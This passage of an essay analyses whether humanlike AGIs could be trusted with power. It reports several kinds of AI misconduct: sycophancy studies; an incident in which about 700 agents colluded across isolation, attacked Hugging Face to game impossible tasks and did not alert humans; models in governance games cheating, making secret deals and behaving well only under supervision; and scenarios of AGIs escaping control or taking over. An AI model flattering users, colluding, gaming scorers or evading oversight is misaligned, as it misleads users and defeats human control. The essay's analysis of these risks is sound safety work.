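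Herd's argument shows that the machine would know the truth, but Saddam's generals knew much of it too. Whether the machine would tell the truth depends on what its training rewarded. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who doesn't know the right answer can only compare a reply with his own opinion, like Prendergast's boss. This training produces sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true.

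In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model praised almost anything users proposed. The company said it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it.

Several studies from 2025 measured how often AI models agree with users. Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three leading models questions in mathematics and medicine, then told them that their answers were wrong. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58 per cent of cases. Most of these changes corrected a mistake, but in about 15 per cent of all cases the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions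 about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone.

Cheng's team then tested the effect of such advice on 1,604 people. In one experiment, 800 of them discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who got the sycophantic model were afterwards about a quarter more convinced, on the researchers' scale, that they had been in the right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. The experiment covered a single conversation about an ordinary quarrel, with no follow-up over years. A ruler who consulted such a model every day about his quarrels with his subjects could be affected much more.

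People also have trouble recognising sycophancy. Steve Rathje and colleagues had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics such as gun control with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, yet people tended to see them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as biased. A ruler who sincerely wanted an unbiased adviser could try several and still choose the one that flattered him.

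A ruler might also get flattery by asking for something else, such as warmth. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and more sympathetic. Although nobody had asked them to lie, the warmer versions made more mistakes, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on some tasks, and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. This counts against Herd's claim that a ruler would have to request flattery and would remember doing so, at least for machines trained as today's are.

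Developers can make models less sycophantic. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in under 6 per cent of its targeted tests, compared with 14.5 per cent for the earlier model. Herd accepts that current models flatter people and expects better ones to stop. If a superintelligence reliably did what its owner asked, an owner who asked for the truth would probably get it. But the pressure to keep models accurate comes partly from customers, who leave if a model is wrong about medicine or mathematics. A ruler with superhuman power might be his AI adviser's only customer, and nobody else could insist that it stay honest with him.

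An honest machine would be most useful for gathering the kind of facts Mao and Khrushchev lacked. It could estimate a harvest from satellite pictures and count cows without relying on party officials' reports. It would have more trouble finding out what people wanted, because they might fear it as much as they feared its owner. Gehlbach's model assumes that people in a repressive country hold back even in private conversation with old friends, so a machine that listened to those conversations could still hear mostly guarded remarks.

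Machiavelli's warning about the prudent minister also applies to a ruler who could not judge his machine's advice. He would have to trust the machine completely, and it could steer him without saying anything false, by choosing what to mention. One commenter on the debate thought it could as easily lead him towards Confucianism or Christianity as towards the liberal values Herd hopes for, and could truthfully tell him that any of them would make him happier.

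### A ruler without courtiers

An AGI that ruled in its own right could count the grain itself, so no inspector could gain by telling it what it expected to hear. It would still benefit from having someone check its judgment for errors. Copies of itself would share many of those errors, so their agreement would be little evidence that it was right. People would be better critics because they think differently, but only if they dared to object.

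A human-like AGI might share Hiero's problem of not knowing whether people loved or feared him. If it had Byrnes's Approval Reward, it would enjoy being admired, and the people under it would soon learn to express admiration. It might judge their sincerity better than Hiero could, by reading faces or comparing what people said in different company. But the more it used these methods, the more carefully people would guard their expressions and their words. It would also have a motive to believe the admiration was real, because believing that would feel good.

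An AGI ruler could promise never to punish criticism, and if it kept the promise for decades, some people would probably come to trust it. Others would remember that only the AGI's own disposition held it to the promise, and they could not know which criticism might change its mind. An anonymous vote would protect them better, provided that the AGI could not trace the ballots or chose not to. The AGI would then know how many people objected, but unlike voters in a democracy, they could not make it act on their objections.

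## Whether many humanlike agents could check one another

An AGI that ruled alone could ignore every objection, but it could not do that among others as strong as itself. If several AGIs checked one another, nobody would need to find a disposition that could be trusted with unchecked power, because no one would have it.

### Rivals, bands and laws

James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, relied on rivalry of this kind. In *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788, he wrote that a government of angels would need no controls. Since people would run the American government, he wanted each branch to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have personal reasons to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who enjoys his own importance will defend the Senate's powers against a president, which protects citizens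 even if he doesn't care about them.

Madison also thought each branch should make its decisions independently. He therefore wanted the members of one branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another or setting their pay. He argued that a judge whose salary depends on the legislature is independent only in name.

Madison saw that a majority with a common interest could still use the government to oppress everyone else. A hereditary ruler independent of the majority might protect the rest, but Madison thought this unreliable, because the ruler might side with the majority or turn against everybody. He put more faith in a large country with so many interests and religious sects that a majority could seldom agree on anything unjust. He expected that if Rhode Island were on its own, its factions would misrule it until they themselves called for someone independent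 to take over.

People restrained the strong long before they had constitutions. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) surveyed small societies without powerful chiefs and concluded that their members deliberately kept them that way. A few individuals dominate most primate groups, but in these societies the followers united to dominate anyone who tried to lead too forcefully. For example, !Kung hunters in the Kalahari called a successful man's meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle," as one of them explained, because they feared that pride would one day make him kill somebody.

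*How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) reports that when a man kept boasting or refused to share, his band teased him until he stopped. If teasing failed, they acted as if he did not exist, which almost always worked. Some groups killed men who kept bullying others. These methods required people who disliked being bossed about and were willing to act together, but they did not require a trustworthy leader.

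The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to machines in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He thought most of the experts at a workshop had missed the larger point when they agreed that future robots must have the right values. Someone choosing a foreign country to retire to, he argued, would ask about prices, friends and the risk of robbery, and would hardly care how its people answered a survey about their values. People living among far more capable robots would be like that retiree, with property but no useful skills to offer. Hanson expected people to live comfortably on their property if the robots settled disputes with them under the same law that the robots used among themselves.

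Hanson argued in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look and act very differently, as long as they are similar enough to use these methods. A human-like AGI would probably meet that condition. But sharing people's values would not make it peaceful. Two princes who both want the same throne fight because their values are identical.

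### What a balance needs

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, explains why agents who don't care about one another might still obey a law. Without one, the strongest coalition takes whatever it wants. Under a law, a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim in every smaller quarrel, so anyone strong enough to rob a neighbour faces a stronger group. To overturn this arrangement, a plotter has to win over a majority before anyone reports him. If each person he approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting him, he has about an 8 per cent chance (0.95^50) of recruiting fifty without being caught. The people he approaches also have a selfish reason to refuse, because a majority that robs one minority may later rob another that includes them.

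This works only while the agents are roughly equal. An agent stronger than all the others combined can ignore the law. Hunter-gatherers came close to equality because even the strongest man had to sleep, and his neighbours had spears and arrows. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes Boehm's view that any such arrangement contains "potentially explosive political tension". Chiefs did eventually emerge in many parts of the world. An AGI that discovered a better way to improve itself might outgrow the others within months, and they would have to notice and stop it before then.

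The agents also need different interests. Madison's senator resists the president because he would lose something if the president won. If both could gain more by sharing the spoils, their ambition would lead them to cooperate.

Finally, the agents must be able to detect abuse and punish it. In a band of thirty people, everyone knows who kept meat from the others, but an AGI's plans might be much harder for its peers to discover. Punishment also works only if the offender minds it. Shunning works on people because they need company and help. It might also work on an AGI with Byrnes's Approval Reward, which would dislike its peers' contempt, but it would hardly work on one that could make friendly copies of itself.

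### Eleven agents or one

Suppose eleven AGIs share power, and abusing it requires the support of at least six. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse it. If their dispositions are independent, the chance that six or more are willing is about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400. If all eleven are copies of one mind, they are either all willing or all unwilling, so the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with a single ruler. If these two cases are equally likely, the risk is the average, about 5 per cent.

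Even slight doubt about the agents' independence greatly raises the estimated risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all eleven would act alike, the risk is about 0.13 per cent, more than four times the risk with independent agents. Adding members would not remove the danger that they all act alike. With 101 independent agents and a majority of 51 required, the risk of abuse would be practically zero, but with 101 copies it would still be 10 per cent.

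Agents can fail together even if they aren't exact copies. They might have learned from the same data, received the same faulty update, or believed the same persuasive argument. If designers installed one edited set of human social drives in every AGI, all of them would share any mistake in that set. Giving them different upbringings would help only to the extent that upbringing, rather than the shared drives, determines how an AGI uses power.

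Independence also helps only if most agents are unwilling to abuse power. If each of the eleven had a 60 per cent chance of being willing, a majority would be willing about 75 per cent of the time, so sharing power would be worse than giving it to one of them at random. Anyone who thinks that power corrupts most people should expect little protection from honest majorities. Madison's approach is more promising in that case, because it works among ambitious people as long as they want different things. Even if six agents are all willing to abuse power, they may not agree on how to do it.

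### The Hugging Face incident

Separating agents does not make them check one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised this was outside their assigned tasks, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's (2026) report for the research nonprofit METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

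The other 500 did not necessarily object. By the afternoon of 11 July, the great majority of the agents then active on the shared channel had joined the attack. One agent that stayed out called the attack malicious. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case, quotes three agents that considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

This looks like a failure of independence. According to Greenblatt's summary, one internal OpenAI model was the main participant and a second accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The 1,200 agents were therefore mostly copies of one model, and we learn little more from their agreement than we would from the behaviour of a few of them. Many also had impossible tasks, and so shared an interest in getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. No agent had the job of restraining the others or stood to gain by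 it.

Some agents even accepted a higher risk of failing their own tasks to help the rest. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher found this concern for the collective one of the most striking parts of the investigation. We would usually admire such loyalty in people, but Madison's scheme needs members who at least sometimes put their own position first. If members will give up anything for one another, the group has no internal rivals to report wrongdoing.

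The incident is much weaker evidence about AGIs with human social drives. These models had learned from human writing, but nobody had built them with the drives Byrnes wants to copy. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not test whether it would have behaved differently with a less frustrating task or a penalty for joining in. They also had to use AI for much of the reading and warned that it was often unreliable.

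A humanlike AGI might report other AGIs because it takes pride in being honest, or keep quiet because it wants their approval. People with both motives often keep quiet, as the milder guards in the Stanford prison experiment did when harsher guards humiliated prisoners.

### Equals who agree about outsiders

AGIs that successfully restrained one another might still treat people badly. The ancient Spartans restrained one another through the divided government that Plato's Athenian praised, which lasted for centuries. But the full citizens, who called themselves "the equals", lived off land worked by the helots, a subject people who outnumbered them several times over.

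The biographer Plutarch, citing Aristotle, says that officials called ephors declared war on the helots every year so that a citizen could kill one without incurring guilt. Thucydides says the Spartans once invited the helots to choose those who had fought best for Sparta, promising to free them. About 2,000 came forward, and the Spartans secretly killed them, reasoning that the proudest men were the most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt this story. But if Plutarch is right about the yearly declaration, the same officials who restrained the kings also licensed the killing of helots, whom Sparta's checks on power did not protect because they had no share in them.

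Herd would point out that AGIs might neither fear people nor need their labour. That would remove two motives for cruelty, but the need for labour was also the Spartans' main reason for keeping most of the helots alive.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why a clear division between groups is so dangerous, and the division between people and machines is about as clear as any could be. People who rob a minority normally worry that some of them could be the next victims. If an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, the robbers can treat the case as an exception. They can also expect others on their side of the line to join without being recruited, so nobody has to risk approaching an informer.

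The essay therefore recommends blurring the line between humans and machines. It proposes the same law for everyone from the start, a wide range of machines and human-machine mixtures, and plenty of trade and friendship between them. This might make it harder to single people out, though AGIs could still distinguish them by ability. Sympathy would also help protect people, and a human-like AGI would have more of it than the uncaring machines in the essay. But the Spartans had human sympathies too, and seem to have felt them mainly for one another.

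Rivalry between powerful agents can also help weaker ones. If two blocs of AGIs hold 49 and 48 per cent of the world's power and people hold the other 3, either bloc needs people's support to get a majority, and might offer them a good deal for it. If the blocs hold 60 and 37 per cent, neither bloc needs them. Even with the closer split, people would live under domination in Pettit's sense, because the two blocs could make peace at their expense whenever they liked.

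One reader of Hanson's essay agreed that shared law matters most, but said it must include effective ways to stop anyone from centralising power. He thought fair markets had existed only where people prevented the elite from cheating, and that people might do so again if AIs were plentiful and competed with one another.

### Whether to spread AI widely

Giving powerful AI to many people would create more independent holders of power. Cousin_it prefers this to leaving the AI with a handful of overlords, because he thinks history shows that people usually do better when they share power over their own lives.

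Herd argues that history is a poor guide here because earlier kinds of power could not quickly create new kinds. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while an AI able to invent weapons or build a better AI is like "a gun that can turn into a nuke". The first person to use such an AI ruthlessly might win everything, so even people who prefer peace would have reason to strike first. Nuclear deterrence might hold for a while, but Herd doubts it could survive constant invention and the spread of people into space.

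Cousin_it replies that the rest of the world would be improving at the same time. If someone used an AI to design a virus in a basement, someone else's AI could design the cure. A police drone could shoot down an assassin's drone, and an intelligence agency's AI could stop a cyberattack. He expects nuclear weapons and other large threats to be even easier to detect. He also denies that mass killing has been getting steadily easier for small groups. He argues that powerful states could always kill on a huge scale, as the Mongols did, and that only powerful states can build nuclear weapons today.

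A cure has to reach people before the virus does. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the public got its first doses that December, after well over a million people had died. Better AI could shorten trials and manufacturing, though probably not as much as it shortened design. The attacker also needs only one unstoppable weapon. If there are twenty kinds of weapon, and defenders have an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each, their chance of stopping them all is only about 36 per cent. Cousin_it admits that a weapon with no defence is possible, but considers overlords a more certain danger.

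Cousin_it and Herd disagree because they have different dangers in mind. Cousin_it is thinking mainly of tyranny, which usually requires one party to overpower the rest, while Herd is thinking of weapons, with which one vicious person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the example of the eleven agents, independence cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 0.03 per cent when abuse needs six of them. If any one agent could cause a catastrophe alone, independence would raise the risk to 1 − 0.9^11, or about 69 per cent, while the risk from eleven copies of one agent would still be 10 per cent. Both can be right about the danger they have in mind, and a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other.

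Cousin_it's examples also involve unequal power, since they rely on the police, an intelligence agency, and what he calls "the big guy with the big AI". Herd points out that whoever could stop every attack could probably also crush any opposition. Weaker AI might still make oppression harder, as privately owned guns are supposed to do. Herd doubts this, because a ruler with superintelligent machines would not need anyone's loyalty and could hide or discredit acts of resistance.

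Herd's own position has a similar difficulty. He thinks that keeping widely distributed AI safe would take such close surveillance of computers and factories that it would concentrate power again. To avoid this, he suggests using encryption to divide control of the surveillance among many parties, and having AIs that anyone can inspect answer security questions while keeping everything else private. Nobody has shown that such a system would work, but it would at least give each party the means to stop another from misusing it, as Madison wanted.

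Competition could also change what the agents are like. Byrnes expects that in a world with many AGIs, their makers would face pressure to replace generous AGIs with ruthless, selfish ones, which would win more often. AGIs might then continue to check one another even after those with human sympathies had been replaced. The law might still hold for a time, but people would have lost one of their few reasons to expect it to protect them.

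There are options between the single owner and the billions of owners that Herd and cousin_it debate. One commenter on their debate pointed out that companies already give most paying customers access to today's powerful AI while restricting the most dangerous uses. The commenter wanted those restrictions to be chosen more democratically, and wanted much stronger protection against anyone who tried to seize the system, including the company that made it. This would separate the power to use an AI from the power to change its rules, so ordinary users could benefit without each holding a potential superweapon.

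A small group could also share control of one superintelligence. Herd thinks this would remove most of the risk of a truly horrible ruler if the machine reliably followed roughly the average of the group's wishes and no member could gain from a power struggle. Much would depend on who chose the members. A founder who picked ten colleagues would probably choose people who agreed with him, and the eleven might then decide as a single person would. Madison's rule that the members of one branch should have little say in appointing the members of another would help more than making the group larger.

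## How an AGI with human dispositions would differ from a powerful person

Unlike Leopold II or Augustus, an AGI would have makers who could choose some of its traits before it held any power, so it would not need ambition to gain power. It would also differ from a powerful person in how long it could last, whom it depended on and where its morals came from. Some of these differences would make it safer than a human ruler, and others more dangerous.

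### Choosing and testing a character

Byrnes thinks compassion and spite depend on separable brain circuits. If so, designers could turn spite down, perhaps to zero, and turn compassion up, perhaps beyond the level of any human. But he expects side effects. In his theory, people sympathise partly by briefly simulating what someone else feels, and leaving an emotion out altogether might damage that ability. Designers might have to keep a little spite, or include it only during training. Other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

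Being able to choose an AGI's traits also helps only if the people choosing are careful. Byrnes believes that most groups now working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it is easy to solve. He worries that such a group would pick whatever motives led to the most impressive publication. Competition between developers would then shape the AGI's character, as competition for thrones has shaped the character of kings.

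Developers could test an AGI far more thoroughly than anyone could test a human ruler. They could put the same mind through thousands of simulated temptations, resetting its memory after each one. If it behaved well in 10,000 independent trials, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it would give in to no more than 3 in 10,000 temptations of that kind. But this figure would mean little if the AGI could tell it was being tested, because it might behave well only to avoid being caught. And no test could include real superhuman power, because the testers would then be unable to end the test.

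The AGI would also keep learning after the tests, so it might have changed a good deal after ten years in power. Byrnes compares its designers to parents, who can shape a child's behaviour at home but have much less influence once the child has lived for years in a distant city.

### A ruler who needs nobody

Herd blames much of tyranny on fear, and an AGI that had secured its position would have little to fear. It would have no children for a usurper to torture, and it could keep copies of itself where no rival could reach them. Until then it might have plenty to fear, since its makers could retrain it or switch it off. If Herd is right, its conduct should improve once that danger has passed.

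An AGI that needed nobody would also lack a restraint that has affected nearly every human ruler. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without people's work. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

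A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and officials, who can apply a harsh law leniently. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. They think the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers helped push states to build schools and extend political rights. If machines did all this work, a government could neglect its people without becoming poorer or weaker, and it could use the machines to stop a protest before it spread.

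Their best existing example is the rentier state, which lives on something like oil revenue instead of taxes. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and its citizens tend to have less say. Norway is an exception, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, and its government still needed human soldiers, judges and clerks.

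*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow process in which no AI has to seize power. Firms and governments replace people with AI because any that refuse fall behind their competitors. Each change makes the next harder to resist, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing laws that might restrain them. People might stay rich for a while as their influence shrank, but later they might be unable to afford land or energy that machines could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

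A single AGI with superhuman power would rule from the start in the conditions that this process leads to. It would need no supporters, so selectorate theory implies that everything would depend on its disposition. History is a poor guide to that disposition, because some kings may have acted cruelly only out of fear, or kindly only because they needed soldiers and taxpayers. An AGI with human sympathies might look after people it had no use for, as people look after elderly relatives. But people would still take up land and energy that it might want for something else.

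### A reign without end

An AGI would not grow old. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of turning bad each year, the chance that it did so within a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. For a king with the same yearly risk who reigned for forty years, the chance would be about 4 per cent. To keep the AGI's risk over a thousand years below 1 per cent, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 100,000. Nobody could establish that the risk was so low by watching the AGI for a few decades.

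The risk may also depend on how much an AGI thinks rather than on how many years pass. If so, an AGI that thought a hundred times faster than a person would do a thousand years' worth of human thinking in ten years, and the 63 per cent chance would apply to its first decade.

A constant yearly chance is a reasonable model if the danger comes from unrelated accidents, such as a hardware fault that damages the AGI's motives, but not if the AGI's character is fixed and unknown. Suppose there is an even chance that the AGI can never turn bad, and otherwise its risk is 0.2 per cent a year. The average risk in the first year is again 0.1 per cent, but it then falls, because each good year makes it more likely that the AGI is the safe kind. The total risk over a thousand years is about 43 per cent, and it can never exceed 50 per cent.

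The risk might instead rise over time, if small changes in the AGI's values built up or if it kept rewriting its own mind. It might also be concentrated in a few moments, such as the first time the AGI could alter itself or create a new kind of mind, in which case a long quiet period between those moments would be little evidence that the AGI was safe.

The model also assumes that an AGI that turns bad never recovers. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning bad and a 1 per cent chance each year of recovering once it had, it would be bad about 9 per cent of the time in the long run. That might be tolerable if it only governed unfairly while bad, but not if it killed everyone the first time it turned bad.

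An AGI could try to avoid change by fixing its values permanently, but Byrnes finds it hard to accept either fixing them or leaving them open to change. If designers fix a value such as opposition to torture, they may prevent moral progress and leave the AGI with rules that fail in a world nobody foresaw. If they don't, they cannot predict what it will want after centuries of new ideas and technology.

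A ruler that never died would at least avoid the problem of succession, which Marcus Aurelius failed to solve. If a new person took power every 25 years and each had a 5 per cent chance of being terrible, the chance of at least one terrible ruler in a thousand years would be about 87 per cent. The AGI with the constant 0.1 per cent risk does better by that measure. But a terrible human ruler eventually dies, and his subjects then have a chance of getting a better one.

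### Byrnes's two arguments for safety

Byrnes distinguishes two arguments designers could give for trusting a social-instinct AGI, which forms its own goals from human-like drives. The easy argument is that the AGI resembles people in every respect, so what is true of people is true of it. If this were so, the experiments on human power and the histories of it would apply directly to the AGI.

The hard argument requires a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce a person's morals. With such a theory, designers could work out what morals a new combination of drives and experience would produce, even in a mind unlike any person's. Byrnes says the theory would take a textbook to explain, which nobody has written yet.

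Byrnes thinks only the hard argument is available, because the AGI will not resemble people in every respect. It probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists are unlikely to copy the relevant brain circuits completely, and he thinks they might realistically hope to understand the fifth of them that accounts for most human social behaviour. The AGI could also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain has real ones. Byrnes does not know whether greater intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious link between the two in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but he considers only Noether a good person.

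Byrnes argues that an AGI raised in a loving family, as is often suggested, would not respond like a child unless it had similar innate drives. He points out that wolves and chimpanzees raised lovingly have sometimes badly injured the people who raised them. He speculates that such an upbringing would probably work for an AGI that did have those drives.

Byrnes published two posts in 2026 that explain why the details of those drives matter so much, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* in February and one about social drives in July. In the February post, he argues that even a kind desire can be dangerous in a machine that searches for whatever actions will fulfil it. A machine that thinks it is good for a person to be happy may try to make that happiness as certain as possible, for example by drugging the person by force.

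A reader objected that a machine might learn from people how to invent things without becoming ruthless, since people invent things and most are not ruthless. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of simulated years and expected to build new sciences, as humanity did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a test of whether an idea achieves some goal would work for that long. He argued that what they had learned from people would matter less and less over time. The reader replied that people also judge ideas by whether they work, and that their social instincts keep them from becoming ruthless. Neither side has an experiment that could settle this.

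In his July post, Byrnes considers what would happen if designers installed such instincts. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that others are happy, might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this, because he thinks it also leads to respect for other people's wishes, and most people would not want this. Sympathy Reward would overwhelm that respect if it were too strong and have no effect if it were too weak. Byrnes argues that some strength in between should work, but he does not know what it is.

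The AGI would also have to sympathise with the right things. People sympathise with their families and not with bacteria, but they differ about flies, and some children worry about teddy bears. An AGI might spend resources on the welfare of toys, or care no more about people than people care about bacteria. Byrnes thinks people often stop sympathising with someone because thinking about that person's suffering hurts. A ruler with strong sympathy would therefore have a motive to avoid thinking about the subjects who suffered most. Leopold ruled the Congo without having to see it, and an AGI could likewise arrange to avoid seeing whatever distressed it.

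### Is corruption a human adaptation?

Yudkowsky thought that power would not tend to corrupt a well-designed AI. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he wrote that for a Friendly AI, one built to have good values, to be corrupted in this way would be "like it starting to bleed red blood". He believed that evolution gave people the brain circuits that make power corrupting. If so, a machine would not have those circuits unless somebody put them there.

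Even if he is right, his argument does not reassure us about a machine whose makers copy human drives, because they might copy these circuits too. Byrnes would leave out the lust for power, and he thinks the drive to feel feared probably has its own circuit. But he does not believe people have a separate innate drive for status, because he thinks status is too abstract for genes to specify. In his account, the same Approval Reward produces status-seeking, obedience to norms and pride in honesty. If so, designers could not simply remove the love of admiration that spoils many rulers, because they would need the same drive to make the AGI honourable.

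Yudkowsky's argument also covers only one way power can make a ruler worse. A reader described another in *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a later discussion of his essay. A ruler has an odd idea, his yes-men tell him it is good, and he believes them and carries it out. The appetites Yudkowsky described would lead many rulers to the same few vices, such as taking extra wives, but uncorrected ideas could lead them to do anything. An AI without those appetites could still come to believe a bad idea was good if nobody dared to object.

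One critic of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether corruption comes from our species' particular history or from pressures that would affect any group of competing agents, including AIs. If such pressures are the cause, a solitary AI might escape corruption but a society of them might not. Another critic suggested that power need not change people's dispositions to make them corrupt. Doing favours for friends is ordinary loyalty in a builder but corruption in a politician, so an AGI as loyal to its makers as most people are to their friends could be a very unfair ruler.

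A third reader imagined an AI that believed it was humanity's only protection against worse AIs. It might kill a million people to keep itself safe because it overestimated how badly humanity needed it, even if it had no selfish appetite. Yudkowsky thought people need the rule that the ends don't justify the means because their brains mislead them about when harming others is necessary. An AGI built on human drives might need the rule for the same reason. With superhuman power, it would have more opportunities to break the rule than any person has had, and nobody to tell it that its reasons were bad.

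### Language models in charge of others

Researchers have begun to give language models authority over one another. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a public goods game, in which everyone does best if all contribute but each player gains by contributing less than the others. Over twelve experiments, they added features of government one at a time, including salaries, oversight, elections and managers who could punish players.

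Once the manager's job came with a salary, every model except GPT-4o began making private deals to win or keep it. Models that had been honest began to cheat when punishment became anonymous. When all the players came from the same model family, the first elected manager stayed in office indefinitely, which is another reason to distrust a government made up of near-copies of one model.

The models also differed before anyone offered them a salary. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated reliably from the start, while Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of its promises. Grok cooperated 16 per cent of the time without a manager who could punish it, and 100 per cent of the time with one. Good conduct under supervision can therefore reveal little about disposition, since Grok would have looked as cooperative as any other model in a test that always included a manager.

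*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) put models in government roles under three systems that distributed and supervised authority differently. An independent judge checked 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking and abuse. The paper suggests that such failures may depend less on which model holds office than on the institutions around it. If that is right, developers who focus only on choosing a good character are neglecting something more important. But no institution could restrain superhuman power, so the finding is a reason to avoid creating such power and doesn't help us choose who should have it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) adds case studies in which models with unequal power exploited their advantage or misled others.

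None of these models is brain-like. They learned mostly by predicting human writing, which includes many stories of politicians making secret deals, so a model might make such a deal because characters in its role do so, even if it doesn't enjoy power. A language model's learned parameters also normally stay fixed while it plays, so these games can't show power permanently changing the model, as Acton thought it changed kings. They can only show that the same model behaves differently in a different position, which is closer to disclosure, where power reveals existing dispositions.

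Experiments on models can be controlled better than experiments on people. A researcher can run the same model thousands of times as a worker and as a manager, changing nothing else, whereas Kipnis and Bendahan had to compare different people or watch the same people over time. If somebody builds a brain-like AGI that learns from experience, researchers could use the same method to test directly whether power corrupts it. They could give one copy authority for a simulated century, keep another as an ordinary citizen, and then put both in the same situation to see whether they still behave alike.

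### Ruling well or refusing to rule

Designers could aim for an AGI that would rule well, or for one that would refuse power and hand back any it was given. An AGI that ruled alone would need an almost complete understanding of what people care about. Byrnes points out that whatever its makers left out of its values might be missing from the future forever. For example, if it felt nothing for laughter or love, both might eventually disappear.

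*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need only produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to go rogue, even if they don't resemble a person's. An AGI could therefore have strange tastes and a poor grasp of human happiness and still decline to take over. The essay notes that its argument does not rule out an AI that fakes good motives, or one that finds a harmful plan its rules don't forbid.

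Byrnes's favourite plan, though he expects it to fail, is to build an AGI that works out the truth about the dangers of superintelligence and tells people, but doesn't act on its own. He compares this AGI to a disagreeable nerd who cares more about being right than about being liked. He says he would not want to be benevolent dictator of the universe, because the responsibility sounds terrifying, and an AGI with a similar temperament might feel the same. It would have to care about the future enough to give useful advice, but not so much that it might escape to put things right itself. Byrnes thinks this balance is possible because some people seem to have found it.

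An AGI that declined power could still end up holding it if people always followed its advice, or if it could persuade them of anything. An AGI that did whatever its owner wanted would give its owner superhuman power instead. If an AGI later handed power back, it would matter a great deal who received it, and people might by then have lost the skills and institutions they needed to take it.

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed making AIs risk-averse, so that they would refuse power even if they had no moral objection to it. Suppose an AI values a guaranteed modest payment at 0.9, control of the whole world at 1, and a failed rebellion at 0. It will take the payment unless its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. The approach could work well while people can still defeat a rebellion. Byrnes objects that once an AI can act freely in the world, it can take what it wants at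 little risk, so payments from people would matter little to it. Risk aversion would not restrain an AI with superhuman power, because it would be certain to win.

The best argument for a good AGI to rule well rather than refuse power is that someone else might take the power it refused. Byrnes believes that once one group has built a brain-like AGI, others will soon follow, and one of them will eventually build something uncontrollable unless somebody prevents it. He is fairly confident that an AGI acting alone could prevent this, but much less confident that an AGI that only gave advice could.

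If an AGI refuses power and later turns bad, people may survive. Suppose that it has the same 0.1 per cent chance of turning bad each year, but has left others strong enough to stop it 95 per cent of the time. The chance of an unstopped disaster is then 0.005 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over a thousand years, compared with 63 per cent for an AGI that nobody can stop. The 95 per cent is invented, and it would fall if people came to depend on the AGI and forgot how to manage without it. An AGI that wanted to refuse power would therefore have to make sure that people stayed able to stop it, even when they found it easier to let it decide.
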